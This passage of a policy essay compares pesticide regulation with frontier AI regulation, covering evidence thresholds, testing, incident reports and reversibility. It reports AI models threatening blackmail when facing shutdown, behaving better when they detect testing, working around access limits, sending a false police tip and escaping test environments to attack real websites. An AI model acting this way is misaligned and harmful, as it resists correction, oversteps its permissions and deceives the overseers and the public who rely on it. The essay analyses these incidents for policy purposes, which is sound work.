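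The European Parliament has resisted two such increases. On 16 September 2026 it voted 383 to 278, with nine abstentions, against raising the flupyradifurone limit in rapeseed from 0.3 to 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, according to Raykova's *Европейският парламент блокира повишаването на допустимите остатъци от пестицид в рапицата* (2026). A veto needs a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so this one passed with 22 to spare. PAN Europe's *Acetamiprid in food* (2026) reports that on 1 December the environment committee opposed higher acetamiprid limits in honey, plums and other foods. The full Parliament would have to confirm that objection to block the increase.

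PAN Europe presented both votes as protecting bees as well as children. The benefit to bees is indirect at best, because a limit on residues in harvested rapeseed does not restrict residues in the crop's nectar, and farmers may still use both substances wherever their governments authorise them.

### Undoing the rule, the residues and the losses

Governments can change a rule within months. Britain ended its exemptions by refusing one application, and the French court annulled two years of permits in one judgment. Neither decision removed the insecticide already in the soil. The French judgment came in May 2023, about 400 days after the 2022 beet sowing. If no more insecticide entered the soil in that time, about a quarter would still have been there assuming a half-life of 200 days, and about three quarters assuming 1,000 days.

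The range of half-lives is wide because breakdown depends on temperature, moisture and soil type. Goulson's 2013 review of neonicotinoids gives figures for clothianidin from 148 to 6,931 days. The upper figure corresponds to a loss of 0.01% a day, which is so slow that an experiment of ordinary length could hardly distinguish it from no loss at all. Repeated use makes the residues build up:

highest level in soil = yearly dose ÷ (1 − fraction left after one year)

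When a field is treated every year, residues build up until the amount lost each year equals the amount added. The level just after sowing is then 1.4 times the yearly dose if the half-life is 200 days, and 4.5 times if it is 1,000 days. After the last treatment, residues take just under two years to fall by 90% with the shorter half-life and about nine years with the longer one.

How long the insecticide lasts varies even more in water. In laboratory tests, sunlight breaks down half the imidacloprid in clear water in less than a day, but in the dark the chemical can last for a year or longer. Insecticide is therefore much harder to get rid of in groundwater than in a shallow pond.

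The two substances in the French law also differ in these ways. Most of the public anger concerned acetamiprid, which EFSA does not regard as persistent, apart from one of its breakdown products. Flupyradifurone stays in the environment for several years, according to the Conseil d'État. It breaks down partly into difluoroacetic acid, which degrades very slowly and can be absorbed by later crops. Its opinion also records a major concern about groundwater. The effects of an exemption for flupyradifurone are therefore harder to undo than those of one for acetamiprid, although the law sets the same time limit for both.

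Populations that have fallen far recover more slowly than the soil, and some never recover. A bird population that lost 30% of its number, as the Dutch study's trend implies over a decade, would need about 18 years to recover if it then grew by 2% a year. A bee species that has disappeared from a district can return only if it survives near enough to recolonise the district and can still find flowers and nesting sites there.

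The Conseil d'État states that affected French bird populations have begun to recover since the ban, but the rise so far is small and could have other causes. The French supervisory council must report every October on the environmental consequences of any exemption. Small changes in bee or bird numbers take years to detect, so the exemptions will probably expire or come up for another extension before anyone can tell whether they did harm.

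## How much evidence a restriction on frontier AI should need

The simplest way to decide whether to restrict something is to compare costs. A restriction costs something whether or not the danger is real, while doing nothing is costly only if harm follows. A government should therefore restrict when:

probability of harm > cost of restricting ÷ loss avoided

Suppose delaying an AI model by six months would cost its developer and users $2 billion, and would prevent a possible cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the attack has more than a 2% chance of happening. A regulator who puts the chance at 5% should order the delay, even though such a delay will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

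The calculation should count only the loss that the restriction would prevent. If rivals would soon release similar models anyway, and the delay would prevent only a quarter of the damage, the threshold rises to 8%.

All three quantities were in dispute for neonicotinoids, but for AI the main dispute is over the probability. Economists can roughly estimate the cost of a delay from a developer's sales, and few people doubt that an engineered epidemic would be a disaster, but there are no past AI disasters from which to calculate how likely one is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who for this reason call estimating such a probability "not meaningful". The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust precise figures. But a government still has to decide whether to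 restrict a model, and if it doesn't, it is acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

New evidence changes the probability as follows:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. Suppose a regulator starts with a 1% probability that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then sees a test result that is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds become 4 to 99, or about 3.9%, which is enough to justify the delay. If the result is only 1.5 times as likely, the probability rises to 1.5%, which is not enough. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify a restriction when the possible loss is large, but regulators need to know how weak it is. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the neonicotinoid case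 to AI, so the parallels that follow are arguments, not research findings.

### Behaviour tests and dosing experiments

Developers test a model by choosing a situation and recording what the model does, much as Henry's and Whitehorn's teams chose a dose and recorded what happened to the bees. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where emails suggested that the model would soon be shut down. In one run, the model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. It attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and models from other developers behaved similarly.

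The 96% figure has the same limits as Whitehorn's 85% drop in queens. It is good evidence that the model can behave this way, but it does not show how often the model would do so in an ordinary office, because the testers created the threat most likely to provoke it. Such tests can still be useful. Anthropic says its later case studies look for concrete examples of bad behaviour so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

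Unlike the bees in experiments, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An unrealistic test can therefore hide a danger as well as exaggerate one.

Low statistical power is less of a problem for AI tests than for bee studies. Whitehorn's team had 75 colonies, but a developer can run the same test thousands of times. Those runs share the same wording and set-up, however, just as six hives beside one field share the same conditions. A developer will therefore usually learn more from a hundred different scenarios than from ten thousand runs of one.

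Other tests measure what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out, according to Bengio and colleagues. EFSA similarly "could not exclude" a risk to bees. Anthropic took this step with Claude Opus 4, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that a developer that might soon need such safeguards already needs them. The expected-cost rule supports this, because even a small probability of harm justifies safeguards meant to block answers only on a very narrow set of topics.

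### Staged releases and field trials

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group of users, then widens access if nothing goes wrong. Like a field trial, this replaces researchers' artificial conditions with real ones. Users bring their own tasks, and the model's inputs look less like a test.

But a trial still has low statistical power when the harm is rare. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each made one request a week and one request in a million led to serious harm, there would be 700 cases a week. A trial of 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of including at least one case. Developers would need about three million requests for a 95% chance.

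The first users may also be unrepresentative, since someone planning an attack can wait for the general release. The comparison group is hard to keep separate, because people without the new model can use a competitor's, just as the control bees in several field trials were exposed to neonicotinoids from elsewhere.

AI developers have one large advantage over bee researchers. They can randomly assign millions of users to the old or new model, whereas Woodcock's team had 33 sites. A staged release can therefore provide excellent evidence about frequent, mild harms, such as bad advice, if the developer shares the data. It provides much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes.

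### Incident reports and bee poisonings

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real computer systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

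In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip concerned an unsolved murder, and in it the model claimed to remember someone who matched a description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

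The incident involved a real website and real police, so nobody can dismiss it the way they could a bee study that used an unrealistic dose. Its cause is also easier to trace than that of the German bee poisoning, because a developer can read a log of what the model did.

A more serious group of incidents that summer showed that it is harder to explain why the model did it. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet (Fortune, 2026). Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Claude attacked one real company's website in four runs.

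The Decoder reports that Anthropic at first blamed operational errors and argued that the models had reasonably assumed the targets were simulated. Its researchers later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway. Anthropic now calls the actions "misaligned" but narrow in scope, because the models kept to the exercises they had been given. The test with the edited transcript resembles the field experiments in which researchers spread dust from treated seed to reproduce the German poisoning, because both tested an explanation that the incident alone could not confirm or rule out.

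Incident counts also depend on how hard people look, as did counts of bees that died away from the hive. Anthropic's first incident happened in April, but the company found it only in July, after its rival's disclosure prompted a search. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four. The Philadelphia police say Anthropic did not tell them about the false tip for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

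The three original incidents involved six runs, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026). That is one run in 23,501. This low rate offers limited reassurance about Claude's behaviour because it also depends on how often someone misconfigured a test. Judging the behaviour would require knowing how often Claude attacked when it had a real target within reach. The six runs are also not independent, since four hit the same organisation and all the incidents came from tests built by one outside partner.

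Anthropic says the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the hacking. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. This restriction is mild enough for a few minor incidents to justify it, but banning the model would have needed much stronger evidence. Cutting access also makes the tests less realistic, a drawback that is easy to overlook. The Commission avoided a similar problem in 2013 by letting researchers keep sowing treated seed for experiments.

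### Developers' evaluations and company dossiers

Of the weaknesses in the pesticide case, companies' control of the safety data on their own products recurs most clearly in AI. Pesticide producers also pay for their own safety studies, but they must submit them for EFSA to check. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary.

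A developer often decides which tests to run, what counts as a pass and how much to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can later help an opponent in court. Investigating its own product thoroughly may therefore leave a company worse off legally.

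The October report shows that developers sometimes publish unflattering results. But Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders still cannot check whether the impact was minimal.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

AI develops quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly, which leaves regulators with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report describes this dilemma without choosing a side because it makes no policy recommendations.

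Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

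They also warn that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have long used calls for more research to delay regulation. The neonicotinoid case only partly fits this pattern, because Syngenta's complaint that the assessment was rushed served its interests but also had some merit.

The case supports their main argument better, because the data that the 2013 restrictions required from manufacturers informed EFSA's later assessments. But the case also shows that process rules can fail, because the bee tests regulators had long required missed sublethal effects. Rules that require AI developers to run tests will have the same weakness unless someone keeps the tests up to date.

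A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues held that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague and objected that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they do not refute the article's argument. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should also help produce evidence faster. The two groups now disagree more about how much a government may restrict AI in the meantime than about whether to produce evidence.

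Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a way to calculate this. A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting something harmless or allowing something harmful. If harmless technologies score 0 on average in a test and harmful ones score higher, the regulator should restrict anything above this cut-off:

cut-off = (1 ÷ d) × ln(odds of being harmless × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) + d ÷ 2

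The letter d is the distance between the average test scores of harmful and harmless models, in standard deviations, so a higher d means the test separates them better. Suppose one model in ten is harmful, so the odds of being harmless are 9 to 1, and missing a harmful model is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With a poor test (d = 1), the cut-off is −1.9, and the regulator restricts nearly all the harmful models but also 97% of the harmless ones. With a good test (d = 3), the cut-off is 0.7, and the regulator restricts 99% of the harmful models but only 24% of the harmless ones.

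In this example, better evidence mainly benefits the developers of harmless models. This gives companies a reason to support testing even if they oppose restrictions.

When the costs are very lopsided or the tests very poor, the test result hardly matters, and Kaivanto recommends restricting or permitting at once. In intermediate cases, regulators should wait and monitor. If the public does not trust the tests at all, people who fear AI and people who fear losing its benefits will reach opposite conclusions from the same science, much as Defra and EFSA did in 2013 from largely the same bee studies.

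Kaivanto concludes that moderate versions of the precautionary principle and the rival "innovation principle" are compatible, because both require governments to consider the harm from allowing a dangerous technology and the benefits lost by restricting a safe one. Stricter versions are incompatible because they refuse any trade-off. Regulators can learn more through a sandbox, a supervised trial whose length and scale are limited to keep the possible loss small. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications but not general-purpose models. That seems right, because a trial of a medical chatbot reveals little about whether the same model can write malware.

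Critics of precaution put the burden of proof on the regulator. Kaivanto cites a 2019 paper in which the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. The paper draws on Adam Thierer, who would permit new technologies by default and deal with problems later. This approach works well for harms that people can repair afterwards, but it gives no guidance on harms they can't.

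AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more narrowly that precautionary frameworks suit older kinds of AI better than large language models, and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. EU pesticide law already works partly this way, since governments authorise products one by one. But rules for applications would not have covered Claude's attacks on real companies, because those took place during Anthropic's own tests.

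### Thresholds in European and American law

Existing and proposed laws set very different thresholds of evidence. The table compares two powers under the EU's AI Act with the pesticide rules and with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| EU review of a pesticide | Solid evidence that raises reasonable doubt about safety | The Commission first, then the manufacturer |
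| AI Act: extra duties for developers | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Nobody; the law presumes the risk, and the developer can contest it |
| AI Act: order to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The Commission |
| US draft bill: order blocking a model | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The Commerce Department, in a federal court |

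The AI Act's computing threshold is a screening rule, like the hazard quotient for pesticides. The developer of a model above it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

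Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Kaivanto reports that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of January 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although the estimate leaves out some later training. Grams per hectare was a similarly rough guide to the insecticide in nectar. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, so computing power may become a less reliable guide. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

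Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, because a false alarm only means some extra paperwork for a company. They probably underestimate this burden for small developers, but few small developers train models this large. The same thresholds would be far too crude for an outright ban.

The American draft applies only to dangers from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its most important requirement is that the danger be "imminent". A 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster within the next two years would easily justify a $2 billion delay under the expected-cost rule, but a court might not consider it imminent. A slow harm like the build-up of clothianidin in soil would almost never qualify.

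Judges would also have a much larger role than in the pesticide cases. The General Court asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error. Under the draft, a court would decide every question "without deference" to the government, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. A fair comparison needs both, as the General Court recognised in its fipronil judgment.

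TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies". One reason to involve a court is that a government that could block any model on suspicion might use that power to punish companies it dislikes. But judges could guard against that abuse while applying a lower threshold.

### Outside audits and registered tests

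Whatever the threshold, a regulator needs evidence outside the developer's control. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, was to review the hacking incidents involving Anthropic's Claude with access to additional transcripts and to employees who could discuss confidential information, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. The St Andrews statisticians showed with Syngenta's raw data that such access matters more than a second opinion on published results.

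The American draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But the evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would be stricter about who may evaluate. Even when the fee does not depend on the result, evaluators have a reason to please the developer, who can hire someone else next time. It would help more if the regulator assigned the evaluator and the developer paid.

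Registering tests in advance, as the EU now requires for pesticide studies, would make it harder for developers to leave out failures. Suppose a dangerous model has a 40% chance of passing each version of a noisy test. A developer that runs three independent versions has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one pass, and could report only that. An AI register could record the model version, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure.

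A register of AI safety tests would have to differ from EFSA's in two ways. Developers test a model constantly during training, so the register should cover only tests they intend to use as evidence of safety. The test questions would also have to stay secret at first, because developers could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

### Where the comparison breaks down

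Researchers can count dead bees even when they dispute the cause, and EFSA could base its limits on a percentage loss of colony strength. The worst AI harms have not occurred, so researchers have no comparable measure for them. They can test whether a model helps with one step of making a weapon, but they cannot calibrate that result against past attacks to find out how much the model raises the risk.

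A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster. Regulators who wait for the first AI catastrophe would have much better evidence afterwards, but too late to prevent that catastrophe.

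The other difference is how quickly AI models change. Clothianidin was the same chemical in 2018 as in 2008, so a ten-year-old study of its toxicity was still relevant. In the year to February 2026, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour, according to Bengio and colleagues, and models have since far surpassed that. Anthropic's blackmail tests in 2025 concerned Claude Opus 4, while the hacking incidents a year later involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. By the end of a study as long as Syngenta's four-year field trial, few people would still be using the model it tested.

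Faster testing can solve only part of this problem, because some harms, such as people's growing dependence on a system, take years to appear. Evidence about one model also applies less well to the next than evidence about one batch of clothianidin applies to another. Regulators could repeat a core set of tests on every new model, which would at least show the direction of change. They could also set conditions on how a developer tests and monitors its models, since those procedures can outlast any single model.

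## Reversibility and lobbying in frontier AI regulation

A government can withdraw a pesticide's authorisation within months, but the residues may stay in the soil for years. Similarly, a developer can switch off an AI model on its own servers the same day, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators need less evidence to hold back a release that nobody could undo, provided that they learn something while they wait.

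### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea to economics. (This is the economist Claude Henry, not the bee researcher Mickaël Henry.) The usual example, which also appears in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government cannot get the forest back once it is cleared, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when it knows more about what the forest is worth. The expected gain from waiting and learning is called the quasi-option value.

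Suppose that using an AI model earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a probability p that the model is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 in each period of use. Everyone learns the truth before the second period. If release is permanent, the expected results are:

release now = 2 × (10 − 50p) = 20 − 100p

wait = 10 × (1 − p)

The second line has no term for damage because a regulator that waits allows the model only if it proves harmless. Releasing now is better if 20 − 100p is greater than 10 − 10p, which is true when p is below 1/9, or about 11%.

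At a probability of 15%, releasing the model now is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth 8.5, so the quasi-option value is 3.5. A regulator who compared release only with a permanent ban would approve the release.

If the developer can withdraw the model, a mistake lasts only one period:

release now = (10 − 50p) + 10 × (1 − p)

Waiting is still worth 10 × (1 − p), so release is better whenever 10 − 50p is above zero, which raises the limit on p to 20%.

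Most real cases fall between these two. A more general version of the limit is:

highest acceptable p = 1 ÷ (5 + 4n)

Here n is the number of periods harmful use continues after people discover the harm. It is 0 for a model the developer can withdraw at once and 1 for the permanent release above. If harmful use continues for ten periods, the limit falls to 1/45, or about 2%. The 5 and the 4 come from the assumed earnings and damage, so the percentages are only illustrative.

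The size of the damage matters as much as its permanence. Doubling the damage from 50 to 100 per period lowers the limits from 11% and 20% to about 5% and 10%. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The example also assumes that the regulator learns the truth by waiting. If waiting has only a 50% chance of revealing it, the limit for a permanent release rises from 11% to about 14%. If waiting reveals nothing, the limit is 20%, the same as if the regulator had to decide now or never.

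Sometimes people can discover a harm only by using the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that this generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption can be reversed. In the example, release would then also reveal the truth in time for the second period. Release is then worth 20 − 60p, which is positive for any probability p below a third.

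| How people learn about the harm | Permanent release | Release that can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals it | 11% | 20% |
| Only use reveals it | 20% | 33% |

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes instead that society learns about the risks over time. It finds that adoption should be gradual and should typically accelerate. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

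The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about learning, and both kinds of learning occur with AI. Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it helps with cyberattacks, but they cannot find out in a laboratory whether millions of people will come to depend on it. A staged release can reveal some of the harms that laboratory tests miss while limiting the damage.

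The neonicotinoids fit the first row of the table fairly well. Scientists learned a lot from feeding experiments and field trials, which did not require farmers to sow treated seed across Europe. But governments had already allowed farmers to do so for years when the most influential experiments appeared in 2012.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can add safeguards, block a customer or withdraw the model. This makes n small, though not always zero, because withdrawal does not undo a cyberattack or delete malicious code a user has already saved.

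Competitors may also have copied some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Withdrawing the original model would leave any such copies in use. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for distillation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

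Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. The chairmen point out that users can adapt the model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Clothianidin breaks down slowly in soil, whereas a computer file can be copied indefinitely without loss. People may stop using an old model when better ones appear, but that does little to limit harm from an attacker who needs only the old one.

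The chairmen's best example concerns Zhipu, a Chinese developer. In September 2026 an American company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Holding back Mythos Preview may have been worthwhile if defenders used the five months to fix flaws, but one developer's restraint could not stop the ability from spreading for long.

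Open weights also protect users from a different kind of irreversible decision. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business, whereas a customer of a hosted model may suddenly lose access. Outside researchers can also study open weights directly. These benefits count toward the 10 that use earns per period, and for a weak model they may well outweigh the risk. The case for waiting is much stronger for the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability than for one that can do only what existing models can.

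### Companies that depend on a model

Even when a model can be withdrawn, its users may have built so much around it that stopping is expensive. Quartz notes in its account of Acemoglu and Lensman's work that it is easier to change course before many industries depend on the new tools.

The House chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that removing the models would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

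The companies' own evidence is less alarming. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If a period in the earlier example lasts a year, six months of continued use gives an n of 0.5 and a limit of about 14%.

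Heavy use of a model does not necessarily mean dependence on it. Airbnb uses a Chinese model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, but that figure does not show how long it would take to switch to another model.

The chairmen's argument about finding the models is stronger. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand Composer 2 on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Spending figures would not have revealed the model, because companies can download such models without paying the developer. Three companies are too few to estimate the cost for a whole economy, but a government that does not know where a model is in use cannot remove it quickly. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

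Companies can also limit their own dependence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a company considering AI: full deployment, waiting and a pilot. Full deployment has a cost the company cannot recover, and a company that waits learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs less, lets the company find out and leaves it free to stop. For a regulator, the equivalent would be to allow a hosted model in a few organisations that keep a tested way of working without it.

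### What a delay in training buys

A developer can also delay training a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions) and protect model weights from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory.

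The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later as a result. Lifland (2026) considers this estimate slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table compares forecasts for these measures and for a limit on the computing power that developers may use to make AI more capable.

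| Measure | Estimated delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
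| 15% cap on computing for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The fourth estimate comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and an intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems improve their successors. The forecasts are for different milestones, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The forecasts are also not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and Larsen and Dean published their proposal on the group's blog.

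If the forecasts are even roughly right, Anthropic's measures fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

But a forecast of arrival dates does not measure what a developer learns or repairs in the meantime. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of the model's weights, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date, but a year's delay would achieve little if nobody used it to learn anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the announcement might describe an ordinary gap between training runs. Outsiders could judge that if Anthropic published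 the standard the model has to meet in January and the results.

### Restrictions can last too

The argument for waiting depends on the restriction being temporary, but governments do not always lift restrictions when the reason for them disappears. In the original example, suppose there is an even chance that the ban continues after the model proves harmless. Waiting is then worth half as much, and the limit for a permanent release rises from 11% to about 16%. If the ban is certain to continue, the regulator is in effect choosing a permanent ban, and the limit is 20%.

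Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility favour weaker environmental policies, and that this effect often outweighs the opposite effect of irreversible environmental damage. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach*, a chapter on the precautionary principle, uses nuclear power to show how caution about one risk can increase another. Operators opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl disaster and connected only 194 in the three decades after it. Given what is now known about climate change, avoiding nuclear power may not have been the cautious choice.

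The neonicotinoid restrictions had lasting effects on farming, such as the collapse of spring oilseed rape in Sweden, but the rules were easier to change, as France's repeated exceptions showed.

The effects of an AI restriction could similarly outlast its purpose if researchers move abroad or investors abandon a project. A 60-day wait is unlikely to drive them away, but an indefinite ban on training might. This risk is a good reason to prefer restrictions with a review date, but it is a weak argument against a short delay.

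### Rivals and worse substitutes

A restriction also achieves less if someone else supplies what it restricts. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but acknowledged that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

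Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. The House chairmen argue that in cybersecurity even a six-month lead can no longer be safely assumed, and Zhipu's model is evidence for their view.

However, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, because the Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil and less advanced technology to steal. The chairmen's own evidence of distillation supports this. Nobody has shown how much Chinese progress depends on copying, so the argument justifies expecting a slowdown to leave a smaller gap for rivals to fill, but not assuming it would leave none.

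Substitutes can also be worse than the restricted product. When European farmers could no longer use treated seed, many sprayed pyrethroids instead. If the US restricted American open-weight models, companies might turn to Chinese ones, whose developers American regulators cannot easily inspect. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) raises the concern that American companies may already have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

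Restricting the Chinese models could also raise prices. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI models* (2026) cites Chinese experts who warn of this and call the inquiry politically driven. The newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest, but the warning is plausible because low cost is one reason companies adopted the models.

### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

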